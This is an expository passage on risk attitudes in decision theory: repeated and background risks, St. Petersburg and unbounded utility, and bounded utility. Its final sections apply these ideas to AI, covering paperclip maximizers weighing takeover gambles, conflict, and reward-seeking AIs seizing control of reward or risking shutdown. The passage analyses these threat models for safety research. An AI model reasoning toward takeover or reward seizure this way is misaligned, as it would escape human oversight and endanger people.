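Wilkinson finds that even where the theorems hold, a risk-averse agent can still disagree with expected value, for example when two options have equal expected values. Given a choice between one sure cure and a coin toss for two cures or none, the agent prefers the sure cure however many times the choice is repeated. With r(p) = p², the difference in how the agent values the two options shrinks toward zero per toss, but the total difference keeps growing.

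Some agents, including those with CARA or with risk functions that jump at or near certainty, never come to prefer the gambles, however many times the bet is repeated. Others would prefer them only after more repetitions than any agent has time for. With r(p) = p⁴, for example, an agent prefers the gambles on 101 cures only after about 1.1 million repetitions. For any fixed number of repetitions, some agent is cautious enough to keep choosing the sure cure. Wilkinson adds that someone who finds everyday caution reasonable can take this as evidence that reasonable people are more risk-averse than single choices suggest.

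The size of the stakes matters too. However many other gambles an agent will face, a single choice can be big enough that the others hardly affect it. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to breed new varieties of wheat. Thoma had suggested that a theory that matches expected value for small stakes is no real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies, convincingly, that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantian ethics because the two agree about most everyday decisions, and that a disagreement about starting a war matters more than agreement about everyday ones.

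The last exception is for agents near the end of their lives. A sophisticated agent judges its final choice in isolation, since no later gambles remain to offset the risk, and it may be cautious about the last several choices for the same reason. Zhao accepts this exception, along with the one for a single decision that outweighs all the others. This exception might matter little for a machine that expects to run indefinitely. Thoma notes that when a series of choices has no known end, an agent can't work backward from the last one, so even a sophisticated agent may accept each gamble.

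### Risks the agent already carries

An agent can be exposed to more risk without making more choices. Its other projects may succeed or fail whatever it does now, and this background risk can change which option it prefers.

An REU agent with r(p) = p² chooses once between one sure cure and a 1% chance of 101 cures. If the total number of cures in the world already varies for independent reasons, roughly along a bell curve, the worst outcomes are those in which everything else has gone badly, and the risk from one donation makes little difference to them. The agent prefers the gamble once the standard deviation of this background is above about 2,850 cures. If the background consisted of coin tosses, each yielding two cures or none, reaching that level would take about 8 million tosses. If the original stakes were 1,000 times larger, it would take a million times as many.

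In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) use background risk to object to Buchak's account of Allais's choices. In a later paper, they add that "no choice is ever really safe or certain", so even taking the sure million doesn't rule out the worst outcomes. Besides the replies described earlier, Buchak answers that hardly anyone ever faces Allais's choices, which are meant to show that a certain kind of reasoning makes sense. That defends the theory as an account of rational choice, but it leaves open how often the reasoning applies outside thought experiments.

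Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a more general argument from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Any agent that prefers more value to less, and cares only about the probabilities of outcomes, should choose the dominant option whatever its attitude to risk. The 1% chance of 101 cures doesn't dominate one sure cure on its own, because it is much more likely to achieve nothing, but it can with enough background risk.

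For example, suppose the background follows a two-sided exponential distribution, in which extreme results become rarer at a constant rate in both directions. The gamble dominates the sure cure once the background's standard deviation is above about 7,100 cures. CARA doesn't justify choosing the sure cure either, because any CARA agent cautious enough to prefer it without the background would assign both options an expected utility of minus infinity once the background is included.

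However, whether the gamble dominates depends on the shape of the background. If the background follows a bell curve, its extreme results are too rare, and the gamble never dominates. The gamble also can't dominate if the background has a worst possible result, because the sure cure makes that result one cure better and the gamble might not. The argument also weakens as the gamble's chance of success falls. If that chance fell to one in a billion and the prize rose to keep the average at 1.01 cures, the background would have to be ten million times wider for the gamble to dominate. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it means agents don't have to chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

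### Many agents making the same choice

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that an agent might face a long series of bets even if it chooses only once. The argument depends on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option by what the agent should expect to be true if it chooses it, including things the choice doesn't cause.

Suppose you can either rescue one person from drowning for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. If the universe contains many agents who think as you do and face similar decisions, your choice is evidence about theirs. If you follow evidential decision theory, you evaluate the gamble expecting many of them to take it too. If you also care equally about every life everywhere, you are in effect choosing between many sure rescues and equally many gambles, so the long-run argument applies again.

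The exceptions also return when the number of agents is finite. An REU agent with r(p) = p² would need about 16,500 copies of the choice before it preferred the gambles. Wilkinson says that 1,000 are enough, which is true for a square-root utility curve but not for this agent. A CARA agent would prefer the gambles only if its α were low enough for it to accept a single gamble on its own.

Wilkinson therefore relies on the possibility that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many such agents. He compares infinite worlds by adding up the value inside a growing region, and he counts one world as better if its total eventually stays higher than the other's, wherever the region starts. By the law of large numbers, the world in which everyone gambles will be better in this sense with probability one. Anyone certain which of two outcomes is better will prefer it, whatever their attitude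 to risk.

This result is surprising for a CARA agent, which prefers the sure rescues for every finite number of agents but is supposed to reverse its preference at infinity. Wilkinson warns that a limit can lack a property that every finite step has. If you keep doubling a square's width and halving its height, its area stays the same at every step, but the infinitely thin line at the end doesn't have that area. His argument avoids this problem by comparing the infinite worlds directly, so anyone who rejects his way of ranking them can reject the conclusion.

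Wilkinson also considers agents whose choices are only partly correlated with yours, and these don't undermine the argument. Agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do would reverse it if they were in the majority. He thinks this is unlikely, because you are one example of an agent who reasons as you do and you probably know of others. An agent can avoid the argument's conclusion more simply by considering only what its choice causes, or by caring only about what happens nearby.

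### One agent with many projects

Suppose a superintelligence has no rivals and controls 10,000 star systems. In each, it can use a safe design that produces 1 unit of whatever it values, or a risky one that has an even chance of producing 2.2 units or nothing. The table gives the certainty equivalent of the risky design. The agent chooses the risky design if this is higher than what the safe design would produce.

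| Agent | One system by itself (safe design: 1) | 10,000 independent systems (safe design: 10,000) | 10,000 systems that succeed or fail together (safe design: 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 1.1 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Square-root utility | 0.55 | about 11,000 | 5,500 |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 0.55 | about 10,940 | 5,500 |
| CARA with α = 0.5 | 0.81 | about 8,120 | 1.4 |

When the systems are independent, the square-root and risk-weighted agents behave almost the same as the linear one. Someone who watched them accept thousands of favorable gambles might conclude that they were risk-neutral, and so mispredict what they would do if everything depended on one event. Zhao makes the same point about Samuelson's bet. If a single toss settled all 100 bets, the colleague would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, which no one who refused the original bet would want.

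A single bet on everything the agent has is like the case in the last column, because the agent has nothing left to offset a loss. Background risk could still push the agent toward risk neutrality if it cared about distant parts of the universe that it couldn't affect. An agent that valued only what it controlled would have no such background risk.

In practice, failures may be partly shared. If one mind designs all 10,000 projects, the same mistaken theory could ruin every one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, and the projects otherwise fail independently. The risky design still produces 10,450 units on average, 4.5% more than the safe one. But its certainty equivalent falls to about 9,930 for the square-root agent and 9,870 for the risk-weighted agent, so both reject it. Adding more star systems wouldn't help, because the shared flaw would be just as likely.

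The agent could do better by varying its designs. If it used ten unrelated designs, each in a tenth of the systems and each with its own 5% chance of a flaw, the average would still be 10,450 units, but the risk-weighted agent would now value the plan at about 10,060 and accept it.

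## The St. Petersburg game and utilities without an upper limit

The axioms have so far allowed almost any utility curve, however bold or timid it makes the agent. Gambles with infinitely many possible prizes are an exception, because they restrict what the curve can do at its far end. The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game. A dealer tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, and pays $2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. The player therefore gets $2 half the time, $4 a quarter of the time, and so on. The expected value is

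½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A risk-neutral player would pay any price for a ticket, although only one ticket in 512 pays more than $1,000.

A concave utility curve can make the ticket's value finite. For someone with no other money, it is worth $4 with logarithmic utility and about $5.83 with square-root utility. But if the curve has no upper limit, a dealer who knows it can raise the prizes enough to make the expected utility infinite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934. The table gives the prizes that would bring each agent 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units of utility.

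| Utility of $x | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Toss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |
| √x | $4 | $16 | $64 | $256 | $1,024 |
| log₂ x | $4 | $16 | $256 | $65,536 | about $4.3 billion |

The dealer can do this for any utility curve that rises without limit, however slowly, but not for one with an upper limit, such as the CARA curve, which never rises above 1.

### A ticket better than any of its prizes

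In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine a woman called Lin who values every dollar equally and is risk-neutral about gambles with finitely many outcomes. She would value the game at $n if it stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when none landed heads. The full game never pays less than this shortened version and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than $n to her, whatever n is. It is therefore worth more to her than any prize it could pay.

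We can't give the ticket a fair price by inventing an infinitely valuable prize, either. The ticket always pays a finite amount, so Lin would rather have the infinite prize.

This makes her easy to exploit. Suppose her ticket pays $16. She will return the $16 and add $100 for a new ticket, because an unplayed ticket is worth more than $116 to her. She would do the same if the first ticket had paid $1 million. After ten such exchanges, she has paid $1,000 in fees and holds an unplayed ticket, as she did at the start.

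Lin can lose money even if she foresees her own choices. In a variant by Russell and Isaacs, she holds ticket A, and a stranger is coming to see her with ticket B, which is for a separate game. He will tell her what A is going to pay and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She knows that she will accept the offer, whatever amount he names. But before he arrives, the two tickets look equally good to her, so the swap looks like a waste of $100, and she pays $50 to cancel the visit. However the coins fell, she would have been $50 better off if she had let him come and then refused to swap. Buchak's agent also paid to avoid information, but unlike Lin, it violated the ordinary independence axiom.

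### What the theorems assume about infinite gambles

The independence axiom concerns mixtures of two prospects. Applying it repeatedly covers any finite number of prospects, but not infinitely many, so Russell and Isaacs consider a stronger axiom, countable independence. Under this axiom, if two mixtures have the same probabilities and each part of the first is at least as good as the matching part of the second, then the first mixture is at least as good overall. It is strictly better if any part with positive probability is strictly better.

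Lin violates this axiom. Her ticket is a mixture of the prizes $2, $4, $8 and so on. It is also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of infinitely many copies of itself. Since the ticket is better than each prize, countable independence implies that it is better than itself.

This problem doesn't arise in the basic von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, a blog post, treats the extension of expected utility to infinite gambles as a separate hypothesis, which the theorem suggests but doesn't prove. Carlsmith warns that the version of the proof he presents assumes bounded utility from the start, which is easy to miss if you've read only the axioms. If we add the ticket to the prospects Lin must rank, she violates the continuity axiom, because she prefers any chance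 of a ticket, however small, to any fixed sum.

Savage's theorem, by contrast, requires the agent to rank every possible act, including acts with infinitely many outcomes. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts how Peter Fishburn and Savage discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage hadn't foreseen. Wakker attributes this to the requirement that the agent rank all acts. He shows that if the theory covers only acts with finite expected utility, utility can be unbounded while Savage's other axioms still hold. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had also found axioms that allow some infinite gambles without requiring utility to be bounded, and the blog post *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms for the same purpose.

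An agent can therefore keep an unbounded utility function if it has no preferences about St. Petersburg tickets. This would be another gap in its preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

Russell and Isaacs show that if preferences are complete and transitive, countable independence is equivalent to ordinary independence plus a condition they call Limitedness. This condition rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some fixed baseline.

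Limitedness still allows some things to be infinitely better than others. One example is Maggie, who prefers any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. She picks whichever option gives the better chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function represents her preferences, but she avoids Lin's troubles. Limitedness therefore implies a bounded utility function only for agents that also satisfy the continuity axiom, which Maggie violates.

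### McGee's bets and Satan's apple

The philosopher Vann McGee devised a series of bets that seems to make any agent with unbounded utility certain to lose. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives this version, in which a dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. All amounts are in units of utility.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Average gain |
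|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The series continues forever, and the average gains add up to 2. Yet an agent that accepts every bet always loses exactly 1. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins 21 on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4. *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument requires only that utility grow without limit, not that it be linear or that any outcome be infinitely good.

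An agent that stops after ten bets does well on average. It has one chance in 1,024 of winning 3,069, and otherwise almost always loses 1. Each further bet makes the win larger but less likely, and an agent that accepts infinitely many bets has no chance of winning.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that such arguments have no force when there are infinitely many bets. They imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and that Eve will have to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Whatever else she takes, she does better by also taking piece 1, and the same is true of every other piece. But she clearly shouldn't take them all. Nothing in the story requires unbounded utility, so the problem comes from combining infinitely many choices. Eve should take some large finite number of pieces, and an agent facing McGee's bets should likewise accept some large finite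 number. If the offers come one at a time, the agent may need a way to commit itself to stopping.

This is a good answer to McGee but a poor one for Lin, who never has more than a few options. Only the number of answers she might hear is infinite. Arntzenius and colleagues could still say that she is rational and just can't control what she will do later. Russell and Isaacs object that the same defense would excuse people who fall for ordinary money pumps, so anyone who accepts it also loses a main argument for the independence axiom.

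An AI that can edit its own code has the same remedy as Buchak's agent. Before the stranger arrives, it could bind itself to keep ticket A, without putting an upper limit on its utility.

### A contradiction without any dealer

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from preferences alone, with no series of choices. He doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. He assumes three things:

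1. The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would give up any of them for a coin toss between a fixed baseline and the next one.
3. If every part of one mixture is better than the matching part of another, the whole mixture is better, even with infinitely many parts.

Suppose a gamble gives a ½ chance of the baseline, a ¼ chance of the first outcome, a ⅛ chance of the second, and so on. We can replace each outcome, including the baseline, with a coin toss between the baseline and the next outcome up. The agent prefers each coin toss to the outcome it replaces, so by the third assumption it prefers the new gamble to the old one. But every outcome has the same probability in both gambles, so they are the same gamble, and the agent prefers it to itself.

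The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a gamble has a ½ chance of an outcome worth 1, a ¼ chance of −3, a ⅛ chance of 9, a 1/16 chance of −27 and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is worth less than nothing on average. If we instead leave the first outcome by itself and pair the second with the third and so on, every group is worth more than nothing on average. An agent that judges the gamble by its parts would have to find it both better and worse than nothing.

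Several commenters replied that an agent need not have preferences over every probability distribution, and that it could have unbounded utility as long as it considered extreme outcomes unlikely enough. Christiano accepts that someone could reject his starting point, but he doesn't think rejecting it would help him, because by his own estimates the expected number of happy people in the world already behaves like the payoff of a St. Petersburg ticket.

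### Can anyone make the offer?

A natural reply to all these arguments is that no dealer could pay prizes without an upper limit. Suppose the prizes are star systems and the dealer owns 2⁷³ of them, about 9 × 10²¹. If the dealer hands over all of them whenever the prize would be larger, the ticket is worth 74 star systems to a linear agent. That is a fair price, and the agent would not want to swap a prize of more than 74 star systems for a new ticket.

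The same reply works if the agent is certain that the universe within its reach is finite. Its utility then has a maximum, even if utility is linear in resources up to that point, and none of the theorems rule out such a utility function. But the agent's attitude to risk hasn't changed, so it will still accept Cowen's bet as long as doubling what it has is physically possible.

An agent that is almost certain it can reach no more than 2⁷³ star systems may still have the problem. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-billion chance to the limit being higher, and divides that chance among limits of 2⁷⁴, 2⁷⁵ and so on, each half as likely as the one before. Each of these possibilities adds the same amount to the expected number of star systems, so the total is infinite. If each were a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be finite. Whether the total is finite depends on how quickly the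 probabilities fall compared with how quickly the limits grow.

The probabilities of large payoffs may not fall quickly enough to keep the expected value finite. One commenter on Christiano's post considered an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could describe, and more to simpler ones. A short program can describe an enormous payoff, so the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink. The commenter suggested that, among utility functions a computer could calculate, only bounded ones always have a finite expected value for such an agent.

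Another commenter considered assigning hypotheses lower probabilities in proportion to how much would be at stake if they were true. Christiano doubts this would work. He argues that if a universe is large enough for one decision to affect an enormous number of people, it could also contain an enormous number of people making ordinary, correlated decisions, so the stakes would be just as large.

### The price of an upper limit

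An upper limit on utility removes these problems but creates others. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each further trade also multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

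| Agent (x is the number of years) | Last trade it accepts | Chance of getting the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u = x | 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| REU with r(p) = p², u = x | 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Expected utility, u = log(1 + x) | 999 | 37% |
| Expected utility, u = x/(x + 10¹⁰) | 13 | 98.7% |

The logarithmic agent stops trading only because the prizes grow too slowly, and the devil could keep it trading by making them grow faster. The last agent, whose utility is bounded, stops after trade 13 with a 98.7% chance of ten trillion years. No prize, however large, would persuade it to multiply that chance by 0.999 again.

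Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three uncomfortable features:

- *Recklessness:* for any sure thing, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that the agent would rather have that chance of it.
- *Timidity:* for some prizes, the agent would refuse even a very slight drop in probability, however much larger the prize became.
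- *Intransitivity:* the agent's preferences violate the transitivity axiom.

An expected utility maximizer is reckless if its utility is unbounded above and timid if its utility is bounded. The same is true of Buchak's rule, because even if the rule heavily reduces the weight on a tiny probability, a large enough prize can make up for it when utility has no upper limit. An intransitive agent might want to make every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, so the devil could run a money pump on it.

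A timid agent may do stranger things than refuse the devil. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two coin tosses for an agent whose utility is already very close to its upper limit after 10 billion happy years. In the first, heads brings 10 billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. The agent may choose the first to avoid the extra second.

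Distant events that the agent can't affect can also change its priorities. If other galaxies already contain vast numbers of good lives, the agent's utility may be so near its upper limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

An upper limit on utility doesn't prevent all long-shot bets, either. In a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was equally good, an agent with bounded utility might pass up helping everyone alive in favor of an action that helps a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the theory is false, the world is already near the limit, so further improvements hardly add any utility.

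A lower limit on utility has a similar effect on how an agent treats very bad outcomes. Beyond some point, extra suffering barely lowers utility, so the agent might refuse to exchange a chance of enormous suffering for a slightly higher chance of far less suffering.

Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas develop a careful version that ignores the extreme ends of each gamble except to break ties. It gives odd results near the cutoff. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

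Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* instead defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He argues that anyone who rejects it must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability against value. They must also either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. He adds that their choices will depend on distant events they can't affect, and that they may have to make judgments they know they would reject if they learned more. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* examines how fanaticism relates to principles under which our choices shouldn't depend on distant things they don't affect.

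Wilkinson's last objection is a weak reason to prefer unbounded utility, because Lin also makes choices she knows she would reject if she learned more. Reckless agents have a further problem with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under mild assumptions, these agents must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite reward. This is because they would already trade the guaranteed reward for the same chance of some larger finite one, and an infinite reward is better still.

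In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Schwitzgebel (2024) responds to the devil's trades by setting decision theory aside in such cases. Russell and Isaacs repeat McGee's complaint that, if utility has a limit, we should give up a thousand happy years for a Snickers bar today, provided those years start far enough in the future. They say they are "not sure what to think."

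These are serious difficulties for a person deciding what to value, but they are weaker evidence about what a machine would do. A machine with bounded utility need not be troubled by them, and its timidity would not make it vulnerable to a money pump.

### How much room a limit leaves

An agent with bounded utility can't be risk-neutral or risk-seeking over unlimited resources, because a rising straight line or convex curve eventually passes any limit. Its utility curve must flatten somewhere, but the axioms don't determine where, so it can be linear, or even convex, up to any finite size.

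Even a low limit on utility may offer little protection against bets that will almost certainly lose everything. Suppose an agent owns one world, and its utility equals the number of worlds it owns, up to a limit of 1,000. Someone repeatedly offers it double or nothing with a 51% chance of winning. It accepts until it has won nine times in a row and owns 512 worlds. It then stops, because a 51% chance of reaching its limit is worth only 510. Its chance of getting that far is about 1 in 430, and otherwise it ends up with nothing.

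If its utility were instead the square of the number of worlds, again up to 1,000, it would accept worse odds. With a 26% chance of winning each round, it would accept nine times, and its chance of having anything left would be about 5 in a million.

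## An AI that makes paperclips: how goals and technology shape appetite for risk

An upper limit on utility leaves the curve free to take almost any shape below the limit. For an agent that wants resources only as a means to something else, the shape depends on how much of that thing the resources can produce and on how much the agent values having more of it. A standard example in AI safety is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If it controls resources w, which could be dollars or galaxies, its utility is

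u(w) = V(f(w)),

where f(w) is the number of paperclips it can make with w, and V is the value it places on that number. The function f describes the AI's technology and surroundings, while V describes its goal.

Applying the Arrow–Pratt measure to the combined curve gives

A_u(w) = A_f(w) + f′(w)·A_V(f(w)).

A_f measures how quickly returns diminish in production. A_V measures the AI's aversion to risk in paperclips. Multiplying A_V by f′, the number of paperclips produced by one more unit of resources, converts it into an aversion to risk in resources. Either term can be negative, and the two can cancel out. For example, if production grows with the square of resources and the AI's utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, the AI is risk-averse in paperclips but risk-neutral in resources.

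### Four paperclip makers

Suppose the AI can have forty galaxies for certain or toss a coin for a hundred.

In the simplest version, every galaxy yields equally many paperclips and the AI values every paperclip equally. The AI chooses the coin toss because it yields fifty galaxies on average, which is better than forty. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI like this that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate.

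Now suppose the galaxies differ. The richest yields 100 units of paperclips, the next 99, and so on down to 1 for the hundredth. The AI uses the best ones first, so forty galaxies yield 3,220 units and a hundred yield 5,050. The coin toss is worth 2,525 units on average, so the AI, which is still risk-neutral in paperclips, takes the forty.

A third AI has identical galaxies but wants only as many paperclips as thirty of them can produce. It takes the forty galaxies because they are certain to meet its target, while the coin toss has only an even chance of doing so. It would make the same choice with a higher target, up to the output of eighty galaxies. Above that, it would toss the coin.

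In the last version, the AI must spend everything it receives on a war with a rival. It wins if it has more than fifty galaxies to spend. The winner gets the rest of the universe and the loser keeps nothing. Forty galaxies are worthless to this AI, so it tosses the coin.

The table gives the smallest whole number of galaxies that each version would prefer, if certain, to a gamble on a hundred or nothing.

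| Version | Instead of a 50% chance of 100 | Instead of a 25% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in both | 51 | 26 |
| Best galaxies first | 30 | 14 |
| Target of thirty galaxies' output | 16 | 8 |
| War that takes more than fifty to win | 51 | 51 |

The AI at war would turn down a guaranteed fifty galaxies for a 1% chance of fifty-one. If it already had sixty, it would refuse a bet with a 99% chance of doubling them, because losing the bet would mean losing the war. If luck also affects who wins, the sudden jump in its utility becomes a gradual rise, convex while the AI is behind and concave once it is ahead.

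The AI with identical galaxies, the one with unequal galaxies and the one at war can all have the same final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible on average, and differ only in their circumstances. When V is linear, u has the same shape as f, so u could be any increasing function, given the right technology.

An AI's attitude to risk can also change while its goal stays the same. Suppose V is a CARA curve with coefficient a, and each dollar buys c paperclips. Then u(w) = 1 − e^(−acw), and the AI's coefficient of risk aversion for dollars is ac. If an invention halves the price of paperclips, c doubles and the AI becomes twice as averse to risk in dollars. It becomes half as averse if a steel shortage doubles the price.

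### A small share or the whole

An AI that buys steel on a large market pays about the same price for each ton, so its paperclip production is close to linear in what it spends. If it owned every galaxy, it would eventually have to use the ones with poorer resources, and its returns would diminish.

The AI's goal can also make its appetite for risk depend on its share of all paperclips. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips in existence, whoever made them, counted in units of one galaxy's output. If there are no other paperclips, a coin toss for a hundred galaxies is worth as much to the AI as twenty-five galaxies for certain. If other factories have already made 10,000 units, the same toss is worth about 49.9 galaxies, close to the average payoff of 50, so the AI is almost risk-neutral.

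By the same reasoning, a donor who controls a millionth of the world's charitable money can sensibly be close to risk-neutral in dollars. That is no reason to be risk-neutral about the world as a whole, because no one else could make up for a loss on that scale.

Even an AI that counts only its own resources can look risk-neutral when the stakes are small. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.000001 per dollar, which finds $1,000 for certain about as good as an even chance of $2,001. But the same agent would choose a 51% chance of roughly $4 million over a 50% chance of the whole universe.

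### Are most goals easy to satisfy?

Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) replied that this drive is less threatening when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but isn't confident of winning. Its choice then depends on how it values cooperation compared with victory and defeat. Shulman's later abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argued that diverse utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions.

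In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work, Anna Salamon considered AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of all of it. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, the AI prefers the 10% chance.

If the maximum is far beyond what the known universe can hold, the AI may bet everything on unfamiliar physics. Even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of making 10²⁰⁰ copies would outweigh all its ordinary prospects. But its success would depend on how many useful experiments it could run, and Salamon points out that this number doesn't grow in proportion to resources. So an AI willing to take extreme risks with the number of copies could still be cautious about losing galaxies, because it would need enough of them to do the research.

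Yass (2024) gives a broader reason to expect concave curves in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*. An agent does the best available project first, and the best projects run out. This argument is convincing for an AI choosing among mines on Earth but weaker for one choosing among galaxies, since distant regions of the universe look much alike and the millionth galaxy may be nearly as useful as the thousandth. Large factories can also be more efficient than small ones, which makes f convex over some range.

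Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raised a more alarming possibility. According to an older version of the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom*, he thinks people are poorly equipped to guess a machine's intentions and can't rule out an "all or nothing" attempt to gain control. This is compatible with Shulman's argument, because even if most possible goals lead to caution, developers might build an AI with one of the exceptions, or put a cautious AI in a situation where only a gamble could succeed.

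### When conflict makes resources worth more

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that the threat of conflict could produce such a situation. The argument concerns an AI from *Risk-Averse AIs* that wants to make blue paperclips and prevent red ones. Its utility is V(p) = 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. If every dollar makes one blue paperclip or prevents one red one, the AI is risk-averse in dollars.

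Dai first suggested that the AI might need to fight aliens who love red paperclips, which would make extra resources exponentially valuable. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote *Risk-Averse AIs*, replied that each red paperclip prevented would still matter less than the one before. Dai accepted this and offered a different argument. If a war will leave the universe with either no red paperclips or nothing but red paperclips, resources are almost worthless to the AI until it has enough for a realistic chance of winning. Around that point, each extra unit is worth more than the last.

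Thornley agreed that in such a universe the AI's attitude to risk would depend only on how resources affected its chance of winning. But he thought this unlikely, and said the AI would be cautious again if it saw even a fairly small chance that resources could make losing less bad.

The AI's utility function helps explain this reply. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. Adding 394 blue paperclips raises it to about −9 million, which removes 98% of the loss. The AI therefore prefers a 10.2% chance of softening a catastrophe this way to a 10% chance of preventing it.

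However, the same numbers limit how far the reply applies. Suppose defeat is otherwise certain, and the AI must choose between a payment that might soften it and a gamble that might win the war. It chooses the payment only if the payment is at least slightly more likely to help than the gamble is to win. A small chance of softening defeat is therefore enough only if the gamble is unlikely to succeed. If V were linear, 394 blue paperclips would remove only a fifth of the loss, so the payment would need to be at least five times as likely to help as the gamble was to win.

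### Reward is different from resources

An AI's goal comes largely from training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. This pushes the program toward the highest expected return,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards.

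Training for high expected reward favors risk neutrality in reward. The trained AI need not be risk-neutral about resources, because the trainer decides how reward depends on them. Suppose a trading program can choose between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing.

| Reward | Sure $40 | Coin toss | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars earned | 40 | 50 | Coin toss |
| Dollars earned, up to 60 | 40 | 30 | Sure $40 |
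| 1 for at least $30, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure $40 |
| 1 for at least $60, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Coin toss |

A cap on reward makes large gains less tempting, but a hard-to-reach pass mark can still encourage gambling. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that when return can take only two values, the best policy is to maximize the chance of the higher one, whatever the AI's attitude to risk. Pass-or-fail training therefore can't distinguish an AI that wants unlimited reward from one that would be satisfied with a little. But in many training setups return can take more than two values, for example because long answers are penalized.

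If an AI came to want reward itself, a cap on each step's reward wouldn't necessarily limit its utility. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. Without discounting, the total grows with the number of steps, so an AI that received the maximum at every step would be risk-neutral about how long it ran. It would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling its remaining lifetime and a 49% chance of immediate shutdown.

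If the total does have a limit, an AI might be 99% sure of reaching it by behaving well. Seizing control of its reward would then be better only if that had more than a 99% chance of success. The limit therefore discourages takeover while takeover is risky, but it would no longer protect anyone if the AI became powerful enough to be almost certain of winning.

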